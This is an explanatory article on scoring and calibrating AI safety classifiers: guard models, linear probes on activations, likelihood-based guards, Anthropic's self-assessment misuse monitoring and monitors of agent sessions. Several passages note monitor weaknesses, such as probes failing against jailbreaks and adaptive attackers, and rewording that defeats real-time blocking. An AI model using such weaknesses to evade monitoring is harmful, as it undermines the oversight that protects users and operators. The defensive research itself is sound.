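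Every model judged every input under 15 prompts for the same task. For example, one prompt asks the model to classify the combined input, while another tells it that it is a safety classifier. Five prompts allow only the letter U or S, five allow a short explanation after it, and five allow a formatted continuation. All 15 require the letter to come first, so the score always comes from the same position in the output.

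The scores varied widely between prompts. The standard deviation of an input's 15 scores, averaged over inputs, ranged from 0.16 to 0.30 across the 14 combinations. For comparison, an input that scores 0.95 under ten prompts and 0.40 under the other five has a standard deviation of 0.26. Paraphrasing the prompt within the same output format accounted for 87% of the variance, and differences between the three output formats accounted for the other 13%.

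We can use this spread to put a lower limit on the error. The label probability p of an image doesn't depend on how somebody words a prompt to a model. If the 15 scores are s₁ to s₁₅, with mean s̄ and standard deviation σ, then

$$\frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15}(s_k-p)^2 = \sigma^2 + (\bar{s}-p)^2$$

The left side is the average squared error of a prompt, and it is at least σ². So for an input with a standard deviation of 0.26, a randomly chosen prompt has a root-mean-square error of at least 0.26 relative to the label probability, whatever that probability is.

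Inputs with unstable scores also had more wrong verdicts. With Qwen3-VL-8B on UnsafeBench, 17% of verdicts were wrong on the steadiest tenth of inputs and 46% on the most variable tenth. The pattern held in all 14 combinations. Part of this difference is automatic, since prompts that give opposite verdicts can't all be right. A developer choosing doubtful cases for human review can usually do better by taking those whose average score is closest to 0.5.

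### Overconfident, but still informative

Weng and colleagues ranked the 15 prompts by log loss in each combination and took the middle one as typical. With that prompt, average confidence in the verdicts exceeded accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points. In all 14 combinations, its log loss was worse than 0.693, which a classifier gets by always answering 0.5. Even the best of the 15 prompts, picked with the test labels, did worse than 0.693 in 8 combinations.

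Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, is an example of this. With the typical prompt, it was right on 74.9% of UnsafeBench, but its average confidence was 99.1%, and 94.5% of its mistakes had a confidence above 0.9. Its log loss was 2.47. Nearly all of that comes from the quarter of inputs it got wrong, so the average log loss on a mistake is almost 10, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 0.00005.

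Gemma's scores are still useful for ranking images by risk. With the median prompt, the area under the ROC curve was 0.79, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A deployer could use such scores to prioritize images for review, but not as probabilities.

Choosing a prompt by log loss is also risky, because log loss depends on confidence as well as ranking. For Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL-8B, the prompt with the lowest log loss on the UnsafeBench training data ranked inputs worse than chance. For Qwen, this prompt misclassified 59% of the training images, compared with 31% for a typical prompt. Its log loss was still the lowest because it was less confident when wrong. Only 29% of its mistakes had a confidence above 0.9, compared with a median of 71% across prompts. Prompt comparisons should therefore include a ranking measure as well as log loss.

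### Averaging over prompts

The simplest remedy is to run several prompts and average their scores. In the equation above, averaging removes the σ² term and leaves (s̄ − p)², the error that the prompts have in common. Because log loss is convex, the loss of the average score is also never higher than the average of the prompts' losses. For example, if an unsafe input scores 0.99 under one prompt and 0.01 under another, the losses are 0.01 and 4.61, which average 2.31, while the average score of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69.

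The averaged score often did much better than this guarantee. In 13 of the 14 combinations, the mean of all 15 scores had a lower log loss than the best single prompt, even though that prompt was chosen using the test labels. Its expected calibration error was lower than that of the best single prompt in 10 of 14. Averaging helped less with ranking. The mean had a higher area under the ROC curve than the median prompt in only 9 of 14 combinations, so most of the benefit came from reducing overconfidence.

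Averaging probabilities works better than averaging logits. Weng and colleagues compared 13 ways of combining the scores without labels, and the plain mean of the probabilities had the lowest log loss in 12 of 14 combinations. The mean of the logits did poorly because one extreme value can outweigh all the others. For example, logit differences of 2, 2 and −20 have a mean of −5.3, which gives a score of 0.005, while the mean of the three probabilities is 0.59.

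A developer may not need all 15 prompts. The next table gives the log loss for a typical prompt set of each size, averaged over the 14 combinations.

| Prompts averaged | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.68 |
| 15 | 0.68 |

Averaging over three prompts gives 60% of the improvement from averaging over all 15. But typical sets of three, five or seven prompts still score worse than answering 0.5 every time, and all 15 score only slightly better. That small advantage is an average across the benchmarks. With all 15 prompts, log loss was 0.62 on UnsafeBench, but 0.74 on HoliSafe-Bench, which is worse than a constant 0.5. Averaging improves the probabilities a lot, but these models seem to share errors that rewording the prompt doesn't remove.

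Developers with labelled examples can instead fit a correction to the scores from one prompt, which takes less compute than averaging across prompts. The correction also worked better than averaging on data similar to the examples. With either method, though, thresholds set on one benchmark exceeded their false-positive limit on the other.

These results come from models without safety fine-tuning. A guard model normally runs with the template it was trained with, so its users have less reason to vary the wording. The results are more relevant to developers who write their own moderation prompts for a general-purpose model, or who edit the policy text in a guard's template to suit their platform. Even an edit meant only to clarify a sentence can shift the scores, and the old threshold may no longer fit.

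### Reasoning before the verdict

Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. This often makes the verdict more accurate, and readers can inspect the explanation. The probability of the verdict token is still available, but it now depends on the reasoning the model wrote as well as on the input.

Chegini and colleagues compared the two modes on nine safety test sets, some for classifying prompts and others for classifying responses. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 127,000 examples with written reasoning and a label. They also tested models without safety fine-tuning. Some of these, such as QwQ-32B, reason by default, and they suppressed that reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning section. The table gives averages weighted by the size of each test set.

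| Model | Accuracy, with reasoning | Accuracy, without | Recall at 1% false positives, with reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.7% | 80.0% | 29.5% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.8% | 80.5% | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.6% | 80.4% | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| K2-Think | 82.4% | 81.7% | 16.1% | 39.8% |
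| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 80.2% | 81.9% | 22.3% | 39.9% |

Reasoning raised the fine-tuned classifier's accuracy by almost four points. With reasoning, it caught 76.9% of harmful inputs at the default threshold of 0.5 but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. Raising the threshold to keep false positives within 1% reduced recall to 13.8%, about a third of the classifier's recall without reasoning at the same limit. The gap narrowed at looser limits but didn't close. With 5% false positives allowed, recall was 46.0% with reasoning and 62.6% without.

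All six models in the table had lower recall at 1% with reasoning, though Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning lost only about two points. The effect on accuracy was less consistent, as two models became less accurate and three others gained less than 1.5 points. A developer who needs few false alarms therefore has little reason to prefer the score after reasoning, at least with models like these.

### How the score becomes extreme

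After reasoning, the fine-tuned classifier gave mostly scores below 0.1 or above 0.9, even for many of the inputs it got wrong. Without reasoning, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and mistakes tended to have lower confidence. A strict threshold has to be higher than the scores of nearly all safe inputs, so even a small group of safe inputs with scores near 1 forces it above the scores of most harmful inputs too.

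Chegini and colleagues tested when the confidence appears by cutting off the reasoning after each token, asking for an immediate verdict and recording the probability of "unsafe". In one example, Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning judged a safe input from ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, and the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start of the reasoning to 99% at the end. The average probability over false positives also rose towards 100%, both for this model and for the fine-tuned classifier.

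Some of that average rise comes from how the cases were selected. A safe input counts as a false positive only if its probability ends above 0.5, so the traces leave out inputs that moved away from "unsafe". Selection doesn't explain why the final scores are so close to 1, though.

The likely reason is that the reasoning usually states or implies a conclusion. Once a model has written that a request seeks help with violence, "unsafe" is an almost certain continuation. The token probability then measures how well the verdict fits the reasoning, and any doubt about the reasoning itself is missing. The probability for the input x alone would be an average over all the reasoning texts r that the model could have written:

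$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(\text{unsafe}\mid x,r)$$

If seven out of ten reasoning texts would lead to "unsafe" and three to "safe", the average probability of "unsafe" is about 0.7, but a single run gives a value close to 0 or 1.

This suggests running the reasoning several times and averaging the scores, but that would probably help on only a small share of inputs. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) resampled a guard's reasoning and found that the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, resampling changed 2.5% of verdicts on text and 7.8% on images. On the other inputs, the guard reaches the same verdict each time, so the average stays near 0 or 1 even when the verdict is wrong.

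Rounding may also contribute to the loss of recall. On two of the nine test sets, HarmBench and XSTest, the fine-tuned classifier's recall at 1% false positives was 21.2% and 78.2% without reasoning, but exactly zero on both with reasoning. Ties at a score of 1 could cause this, but so could a few safe inputs with the highest scores. Repeating the comparison with logit differences would show how much of the loss is due to rounding.

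### Asking the model how sure it is

Another way to get a score is to ask the model to state one. Chegini and colleagues had QwQ-32B give a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, and compared the stated confidence with the token probability from the same prompt.

| Recall at 1% false positives | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

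Reasoning improved the stated confidence, but it remained slightly worse than the token probability after reasoning and half as good as the token probability without reasoning. On three of the nine test sets, stated confidence had zero recall in both modes. The two kinds of score ranked inputs similarly overall, with rank correlations of 0.86 without reasoning and 0.81 with it. Stated confidence probably did worse because it takes only a limited number of values. If a model gives hundreds of inputs a score of 95, a threshold has to flag all of them or none, just as with rounding ties, and extra numerical precision can't separate them.

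The table also shows that, with reasoning, recall from the token probability was higher under the prompt that asked for a confidence (16.8%) than under the ordinary prompt (8.1%), with the same model and test sets. Without reasoning, the two prompts gave nearly equal recall.

### Combining the two modes

Reasoning doesn't always reduce recall at a strict false-positive limit. Chegini and colleagues also tested hallucination detection, where the classifier judges whether the documents supplied with a question support an answer. On CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B had a recall of 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without, at a 1% false-positive rate. Its false-positive rate was only 2.4% at the default threshold, so the threshold didn't have to move far.

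Neither mode is better everywhere, so the researchers averaged the two scores with equal weight. On CovidQA, the average reached 79.2%, higher than either mode alone. For hallucination detection in general, it matched or beat the better mode on both accuracy and recall.

The safety results are less striking. Among five models tested without fine-tuning, the average had the highest accuracy of the three options for three models. Its recall at 1% false positives ranged from about three points below the figure without reasoning to about one point above it. Qwen2.5-32B, for instance, had 82.2% accuracy and 33.0% recall with the average, compared with 81.8% and 24.1% with reasoning alone and 80.5% and 36.1% without reasoning. A deployer who already uses reasoning can average the scores to recover most of the lost recall with little extra computation. If only recall at a strict false-positive limit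 matters, leaving out the reasoning takes less computation and works about as well.

They also tried telling the models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, this raised the recall of QwQ-32B with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%, and that of K2-Think from 35.9% to 55.0%. The instruction made less difference without reasoning, but the models still did better overall without reasoning at the strict limit.

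### A partial replication

Na provides the closest later test, and it supports the recall finding more than the accuracy finding. At a 1% false positive rate, a guard that reasons had 10.1% recall, while a small classifier trained on the same data without reasoning had 44.8%. These figures resemble those for the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. But the small classifier is also a different type of network, a 395-million-parameter encoder that reads the whole text at once and has a separate output for the label, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

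Na tested the effect of reasoning on accuracy more cleanly, by training the same language model, Llama-3.2-1B, once to write reasoning and a verdict and once to write only the verdict. Average F1 over the public test sets was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. The accuracy gain that Chegini and colleagues found for their fine-tuned classifier may therefore be partly due to their training examples, which all contained reasoning. Their fine-tuning raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy by 2.9 points when the model reasoned and lowered it by 3.1 points when it didn't.

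The two papers also report different patterns during the reasoning. Na trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict the verdict at the end of the reasoning, then applied it at earlier points. Its confidence in "harmful" was about 0.67 both early and late, which suggests that the guard's verdict was fixed before it wrote the explanation. This is compatible with the rising traces if most verdicts are fixed from the start and many of the exceptions are false positives. The probe also measures something different from the verdict token's probability, which can become more extreme while the activations still favour the same answer by a similar margin.

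Na points out that recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on the order of the scores, so temperature scaling can't bring back the recall that a reasoning guard loses.

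## Scores from classifier heads, internal activations, likelihoods and stated ratings

A developer who needs a finer score than the verdict token provides, or one that takes less compute, can add an output built for scoring, read the model's internal activations, compare how likely the text is under each label, or ask the model for a number.

### A trained classifier head

A classifier head is a small set of extra weights that turns a model's internal representation of an input into a score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* describes ResponseGuard, a guard with an unusual head. Its 2-billion-parameter model takes a user's request, an assistant's response and an optional image, and condenses them into one vector, h. The head then computes the cosine similarity between h and each of six reference vectors learned in training, two for safe content and four for harmful content.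 Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

The head then combines the similarities within each bank of reference vectors, using a formula known as log-mean-exp:

$$z_c=\ln\left(\frac{1}{K_c}\sum_{k=1}^{K_c} e^{\cos(h,\,r_k^c)/\beta}\right)$$

Here c is the bank (safe or harmful), K is the number of reference vectors in it, r is a reference vector, and β is 0.2. The final score is σ(z_harm − z_safe), where σ is now the sigmoid function, which also converts a logit difference into a verdict-token probability.

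Suppose a response has a similarity of 0.8 with one harmful reference and 0.1 with the other three, and similarities of 0.3 and 0.2 with the two safe references. Then z_harm is 2.70, z_safe is 1.28, and the score is 0.81. Using only the largest similarity in each bank would give 0.92, and using the averages would give 0.53. The log-mean-exp score falls between them, so a response can score high by resembling a single kind of harm, though not as high as it would with the maximum.

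Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so the logit difference can't exceed 10 and the score can't exceed 0.99995, whereas training can increase an ordinary output's logits without limit. Scores can still saturate, because a bfloat16 score rounds to 1 once the logit difference reaches 6.2.

ResponseGuard's scores were well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. The reasoning guard in the same comparison had saturated scores and lost most of its recall at a 1% false-positive rate. We can't attribute the difference to the head's formula, because the two guards have different base models and training objectives, and the paper includes no version of ResponseGuard with a hard maximum. ResponseGuard probably has higher recall at a 1% false-positive rate, but the paper doesn't report it.

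The scores help identify doubtful cases. ResponseGuard's error rate was 17.2% on all cases and 5.5% on the half where it was most confident. It took 68 milliseconds to reach a verdict, while the reasoning guard took about 10 seconds. ResponseGuard's average F1 was 77.3 on responses and 75.9 on prompts, compared with 76.6 and 78.7 for the reasoning guard.

ResponseGuard is weakest on images, where its precision averaged 67.7%, compared with 81.7% on text. A head like ResponseGuard's is also harder to adapt to a new policy, because it learns the policy from its training labels and has to be retrained when the policy changes. Many guard models instead read the policy as part of their prompt, where a deployer can edit it.

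### Linear probes on internal activations

A deployed language model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. A linear probe takes the activations x at one layer and computes

$$s = \sigma(w\cdot x + b)$$

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. This is logistic regression, and with log loss and binary labels its target is again the label probability. The probe adds almost no cost, because the deployed model has to compute the activations anyway.

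*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes, which were more elaborate than a linear probe, performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The work informed probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

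A probe's score can also determine when to run a classifier that needs more compute. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds. Their system allows inputs that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a prompted language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash classifying about 8% of inputs, the error rate was lower than with the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. The two-threshold system requires a score that is informative in the middle of its range, which a saturated guard can't provide.

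Probes are fragile on inputs unlike their training data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and that training on long prompts cost more than ten times as much for similar results. Better ways of combining token scores improved performance on long prompts. The new designs only partly solved the problems with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and conversations with many turns, and they did little against attackers who adapt to the probe.

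A probe can still work after the developer updates the model it reads. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested this in four model families. Probes trained on a base model to detect harmful requests separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well on a chat model and a reasoning model derived from it as on the base model, even though the direction that distinguishes harmful prompts had rotated by up to 35 degrees during further training.

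The same probes seem to rely partly on alarming vocabulary. On a test designed to defeat keyword matching, they clearly beat a classifier that used only a prompt's words. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A developer whose users often ask how to "kill" a computer process should measure false positives on those users' prompts before relying on a probe.

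### How well each label explains the text

Most guards estimate the probability of a label given a text, but Lek and colleagues' LLaDA-Guard estimates the probability of the text given each label. It is a masked diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next word.

To score a prompt, LLaDA-Guard hides a random 15% of its tokens and predicts them twice, once with the label "unsafe" in view and once with the label "safe". It does this with three random selections per label, scales the results up to the length of the whole prompt, and takes the difference:

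$$s = \ln P(\text{text}\mid\text{unsafe}) - \ln P(\text{text}\mid\text{safe})$$

If the hidden words are easier to predict under "unsafe", s is positive. Bayes' rule turns s into a probability once we also know the base rate π:

$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{text})=\sigma\left(s+\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right)$$

LLaDA-Guard assumes a base rate of 50%, which makes the second term zero. With s = 2, the score is 0.88. If only 1% of traffic were harmful, the same s would correspond to a probability of 0.07. Other guards' scores also depend on a base rate, that of their training data, but in LLaDA-Guard the base rate is a separate term that a deployer can change.

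This approach is attractive because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score would have higher recall at any given false-positive rate if the two likelihoods were exact. LLaDA-Guard only estimates them, and the estimates are noisy for short texts. In a 40-token prompt, each selection hides 6 tokens, and the scaling multiplies their contribution by 6.7. If one hidden token's log probability is 0.5 higher under "unsafe", that selection's estimate of s rises by 3.3 and the average over three selections rises by 1.1. Lek and colleagues found that using more selections mainly improved calibration.

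Across seven test sets, LLaDA-Guard had an average expected calibration error of 8.75%, the lowest of 13 guards. Llama Guard 3's average was only slightly higher, at 9.5%, and its error on OpenAI's moderation dataset was much lower (7.1%, compared with 16.0% for LLaDA-Guard). The other two measures provide stronger evidence for LLaDA-Guard, which also had the best average Brier score (0.085, compared with 0.098 for the runner-up) and the best log loss (0.33, compared with 0.35).

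Lek and colleagues also measured how often each guard was wrong with more than 90% confidence, because changing the threshold is least likely to fix these mistakes. They plot the rates but don't list them. LLaDA-Guard's rate is among the lowest, and the rate for Qwen3Guard, which ranked inputs best, is substantially higher.

To check whether the scoring method matters, they used the same trained weights to predict the word "safe" or "unsafe" directly. Average F1 across the five test sets compared was 79.2 with direct prediction and 83.3 with the likelihood method. The comparison is biased towards the likelihood method because the model was trained to reconstruct text, not to predict the verdict. It also measures only F1 and AUPRC, not calibration, so the good calibration could still come from the base model or the training data.

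The likelihood method has a clearer advantage when judging responses. Lek and colleagues attached 250 safe responses first to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one. A guard that judges the response should give the same verdict both times. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses called unsafe rose by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. The share hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which have separate templates for prompts and responses, so a developer can also avoid the problem without likelihoods.

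The main cost is computation. Three selections for each of two labels require six evaluations of the text, whereas a verdict token needs one.

### Stated ratings and votes

A developer can also ask a language model to rate an input, for example from 0 to 9. This requires no training or access to the model's internals, and the developer can choose what the rating measures. "How likely is it that this violates the policy?" and "How bad would the harm be?" should get different answers for the haircut insult. However, a developer can't treat a rating of 8 as a probability of 0.8 without checking the ratings against labelled data.

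Stated ratings are coarse. On a scale from 0 to 100, models mostly answer with round numbers such as 80, 85, 90 and 95, probably because people do the same in the text that models learn from. Models may therefore regularly use only about ten of the 101 possible values. This probably made stated confidence perform worse in the tests by Chegini and colleagues.

If the model's token probabilities are available, the expected rating is much finer. It is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability of each:

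$$E = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k\,P(k)$$

Suppose the model gives the ratings 7, 8 and 9 probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30 for one input, and 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05 for another. The most likely rating is 8 for both inputs, but the expected ratings are 8.2 and 7.7.

A scale of single digits makes this calculation simple. On a scale to 100, a model that writes one digit at a time begins 8, 80 and 85 with the same token, so the developer also needs the probabilities of the digits that follow. The average can also hide how widely the probability is spread. A model that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 9 has an expected rating of 5, the same as one that puts all its probability on 5. If the model writes out its reasoning first, it may put nearly all its probability on one rating, as it does with the verdict token, and the average will then be close to that rating.

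When the probabilities aren't available, the developer can run the model several times with random sampling and use the share of runs that answer "unsafe". Ten runs can produce only 11 different scores. They are also noisy, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where p is the model's probability of answering "unsafe" and n is the number of runs. For p = 0.7 and ten runs this is 0.14, and getting it down to 0.02 would take 525 runs.

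A vote works worst at the top of the scale. An input with p = 0.9 gets ten "unsafe" votes out of ten 35% of the time, and one with p = 0.99 gets them 90% of the time, so the inputs with unanimous votes include both kinds. As with rounding, such ties can make a strict false-positive limit impossible to meet. A vote makes sense mainly for models that reason before answering or whose provider hides token probabilities. For a model that answers immediately, one pass gives p exactly, while a vote takes more compute and only estimates it.

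### Anthropic's self-assessment

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a stated rating to monitor its own traffic. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction asking for a safety assessment. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

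The assessment takes little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation and still has the intermediate results in memory (the KV cache). A separate guard would have to process the whole conversation again. A Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the extra computation at under 2%.

According to the same account, Claude learned the task from assessments by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and further training rewarded it for giving priority scores close to that model's. The priority score therefore isn't a label probability. In another article on the site, 凤凰网's *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝：你聊的每句话，它都在后台悄悄举报* (2026), a conversation in which Claude wrote ransomware got a 10, and one in which it refused a harmful request got a 5. The score seems to combine severity with what happened in the conversation, since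 a refused request needs less urgent review however bad it was.

On Claude Fable 5, at a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, not recall against human judgment. Misuse that the stronger classifier misses doesn't lower the 78%, and if self-assessment catches it, it counts as a false positive. This happens to some extent, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. On the other hand, Claude may have inherited the blind spots of the model that taught it. If the stronger classifier shares them, both will miss the same cases without lowering the agreement figures.

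The priority score matters because most flags are likely to be false alarms. Suppose the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 conversations in a million. At the reported rates, self-assessment would flag 780 of those and 9,990 others, or 10,770 in total. Reviewers who can read only a few hundred of these need the score to rank them well.

凤凰网 reports that self-assessment improved with model size in a test of four sizes, with recall at a 1% false-positive rate rising from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. The 96% presumably comes from different test data than the 78%. Self-assessment did poorly at blocking attacks in real time, reducing attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers who see a block can keep rewording the request. Anthropic instead collects the flags in the background, groups them by organisation each night, and sends accounts with several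 high-priority flags in a day to its safety team.

### Combining scores across harm categories

Many classifiers give each harm category its own score, and the deployer has to turn these into one decision. The usual rule is to take the maximum, which amounts to flagging an input if any category reaches the threshold. This raises the false-positive rate with every category added, because each one is another chance for a safe input to score too high by mistake. If each of m categories wrongly flags a share α of safe inputs, and the mistakes are independent, the overall false-positive rate is

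$$1-(1-\alpha)^m$$

With α at 1%, this rate is 1% for one category, 4.9% for five and 11.4% for twelve. Real mistakes overlap across categories. For example, a crude joke may score high for both harassment and sexual content. The true rate therefore usually lies between 1% and these figures.

Raising the threshold can reduce the overall false positive rate, but it also lowers recall. Suppose that safe inputs have logits with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every category, and that harmful inputs have a mean of 3 in the one category that applies to them. With a single category, a threshold of 2.33 keeps false positives at 1% and catches 75% of harmful inputs. With twelve independent categories, keeping that 1% rate overall requires a threshold of 3.14, and recall falls to 45%. Adding a category that catches little real harm can therefore reduce the classifier's recall at a given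 false positive rate.

The maximum also isn't the probability that an input is harmful in some way. If three categories each have a calibrated probability of 0.3, that probability could be as low as 0.3, if the harms always occur together, or as high as 0.9, if they never do. If they are independent, it is

$$1-(1-0.3)^3 = 0.66$$

A developer who wants one calibrated score is better off training a separate output on the overall label and using the category scores to explain flags or apply different thresholds to different harms.

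### Combining scores across tokens

A probe that scores every token has the same problem on a larger scale, because any of the thousands of tokens in a long document could trigger a false alarm. Averaging the scores of all the tokens avoids this but dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage. Kramár and colleagues compare several compromises. One keeps a moving average that gives half the weight to the newest token and half to everything before it, then uses the highest value of that average. Another averages the scores in every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average.

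The following invented cases show how the rules differ. Ordinary tokens have a logit of −1 and suspicious tokens have a logit of 5. A result above 0 means a score above 0.5. The last rule uses a plain average in each window, while Kramár and colleagues weight the tokens.

| Rule | One suspicious token in 1,000 | Ten in a row in 1,000 | Ten in a row in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −0.99 | −0.94 | 2.0 |
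| Maximum | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Highest moving average | 2.0 | 4.99 | 4.99 |
| Highest ten-token window | −0.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The mean detects the harmful passage only in the short text. The maximum and the moving average detect it in both texts, but they also flag the isolated token. Only the ten-token window classifies all three cases correctly, though it could miss a harmful passage of one or two tokens. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected uses such windows. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes another system that scores every token with linear probes and combines the scores so that isolated spikes cause fewer false positives.

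Monitors score long sessions with an AI agent in chunks, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the session. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tests monitors on 6,282 such sessions containing 116,589 scored chunks, or about 19 per session. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless chunks, independently of each other, it would interrupt about 17% of harmless 19-chunk sessions. To interrupt only 1% of them, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per chunk. The paper therefore calibrates thresholds on whole sessions, with one threshold for the user's requests and another for the model's assistance.

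## Graded targets from several human judgments

If a dataset keeps several annotators' answers for each input, a classifier can train on a graded target even when every answer was yes or no. The builder can use the share of annotators who chose "harmful", jointly estimate the input's severity and the annotators' strictness, or ask annotators which of two inputs is worse.

### The share of annotators as a target

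Suppose four of five annotators call a prompt harmful. A majority vote turns their answers into a target of 1, while a soft label keeps the share, 0.8. The classifier can train on the share t with the usual log loss, also known as cross-entropy:

$$L(s) = -t\ln s - (1-t)\ln(1-s)$$

For this prompt, that loss equals the average log loss over the five answers, because four contribute −ln s and one contributes −ln(1 − s). Training on shares therefore has the same target as training on each answer separately, which is the probability that a single annotator says "harmful".

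With a target of 0.8, the loss is lowest at a score of 0.8 (a logit difference of 1.39), where it is 0.50. Raising the difference to 4, which gives a score of 0.98, increases the loss to 0.82. With a majority label of 1, the same change would reduce the loss. Soft labels therefore remove some of the pressure towards saturation, but only for inputs where annotators disagree. An input that all five annotators call harmful still has a target of 1, so a larger logit difference always lowers its loss.

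The share of annotators who call an input harmful is also a rough estimate when there are only a few annotators. If 70% of all possible annotators would call an input harmful, the share among five chosen at random has a standard deviation of 0.20. The network has to average out this noise over similar inputs, as it does with single labels.

### The Perspective API

The best-known score of this kind comes from the Perspective API, a free service from Google subsidiary Jigsaw that has rated the toxicity of online comments since 2017. In *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive people out of the conversation. According to Perspective's developer documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub question, a toxicity score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would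 perceive the comment as toxic.

If 6 of 10 raters call a comment toxic, its training label is 0.6, according to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023). Civil Comments, a public dataset that Jigsaw helped to build, stores toxicity as the fraction of annotators who marked a comment toxic, according to TensorFlow. Most comments in one Jigsaw release had only 3 to 10 raters, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later model that was trained with cross-entropy on 38 million human-labelled records and outputs a value between 0 and 1.

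Researchers often accept the documentation's interpretation of the score. For example, *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) takes a score of 0.7 to mean that 7 out of 10 people would consider the comment toxic. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. They dispute this interpretation, arguing that the score does not correspond to annotator agreement, severity or the prevalence of toxic comments.

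According to Jigsaw's documentation from 2017, the company normalised scores against a dataset that was half toxic. If a score of 0.8 means that 80% of similar comments in such a dataset are toxic, then about 17% of similar comments would be toxic in a forum where 5% of all comments are. These percentages are shares of comments, and the same number can't generally also be the share of readers who would find a comment toxic. Jigsaw may have changed the procedure since 2017, but users had no way to check.

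The labels are also based on a broader definition of toxicity than the public one, which requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away. The annotation instructions let raters call a comment toxic for either reason alone. Even a perfectly calibrated score would therefore estimate rater agreement under the broader definition.

Hartmann and colleagues also describe how Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a changelog. Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of text openings for language models. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Anyone who kept a threshold set on the old scores would have flagged far fewer comments.

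Jigsaw will close Perspective after December 31, 2026, and won't help users migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can still study it.

### Agreement is not severity

Even a perfect estimate of the share of raters who call a comment toxic would measure agreement rather than severity, so a mild insult and a death threat both get 1 if everyone finds them toxic. Perspective has a separate "severe toxicity" score, which amounts to a second yes-or-no question with a higher cutoff. It can separate the threat from the insult, but not two comments that everyone considers severe.

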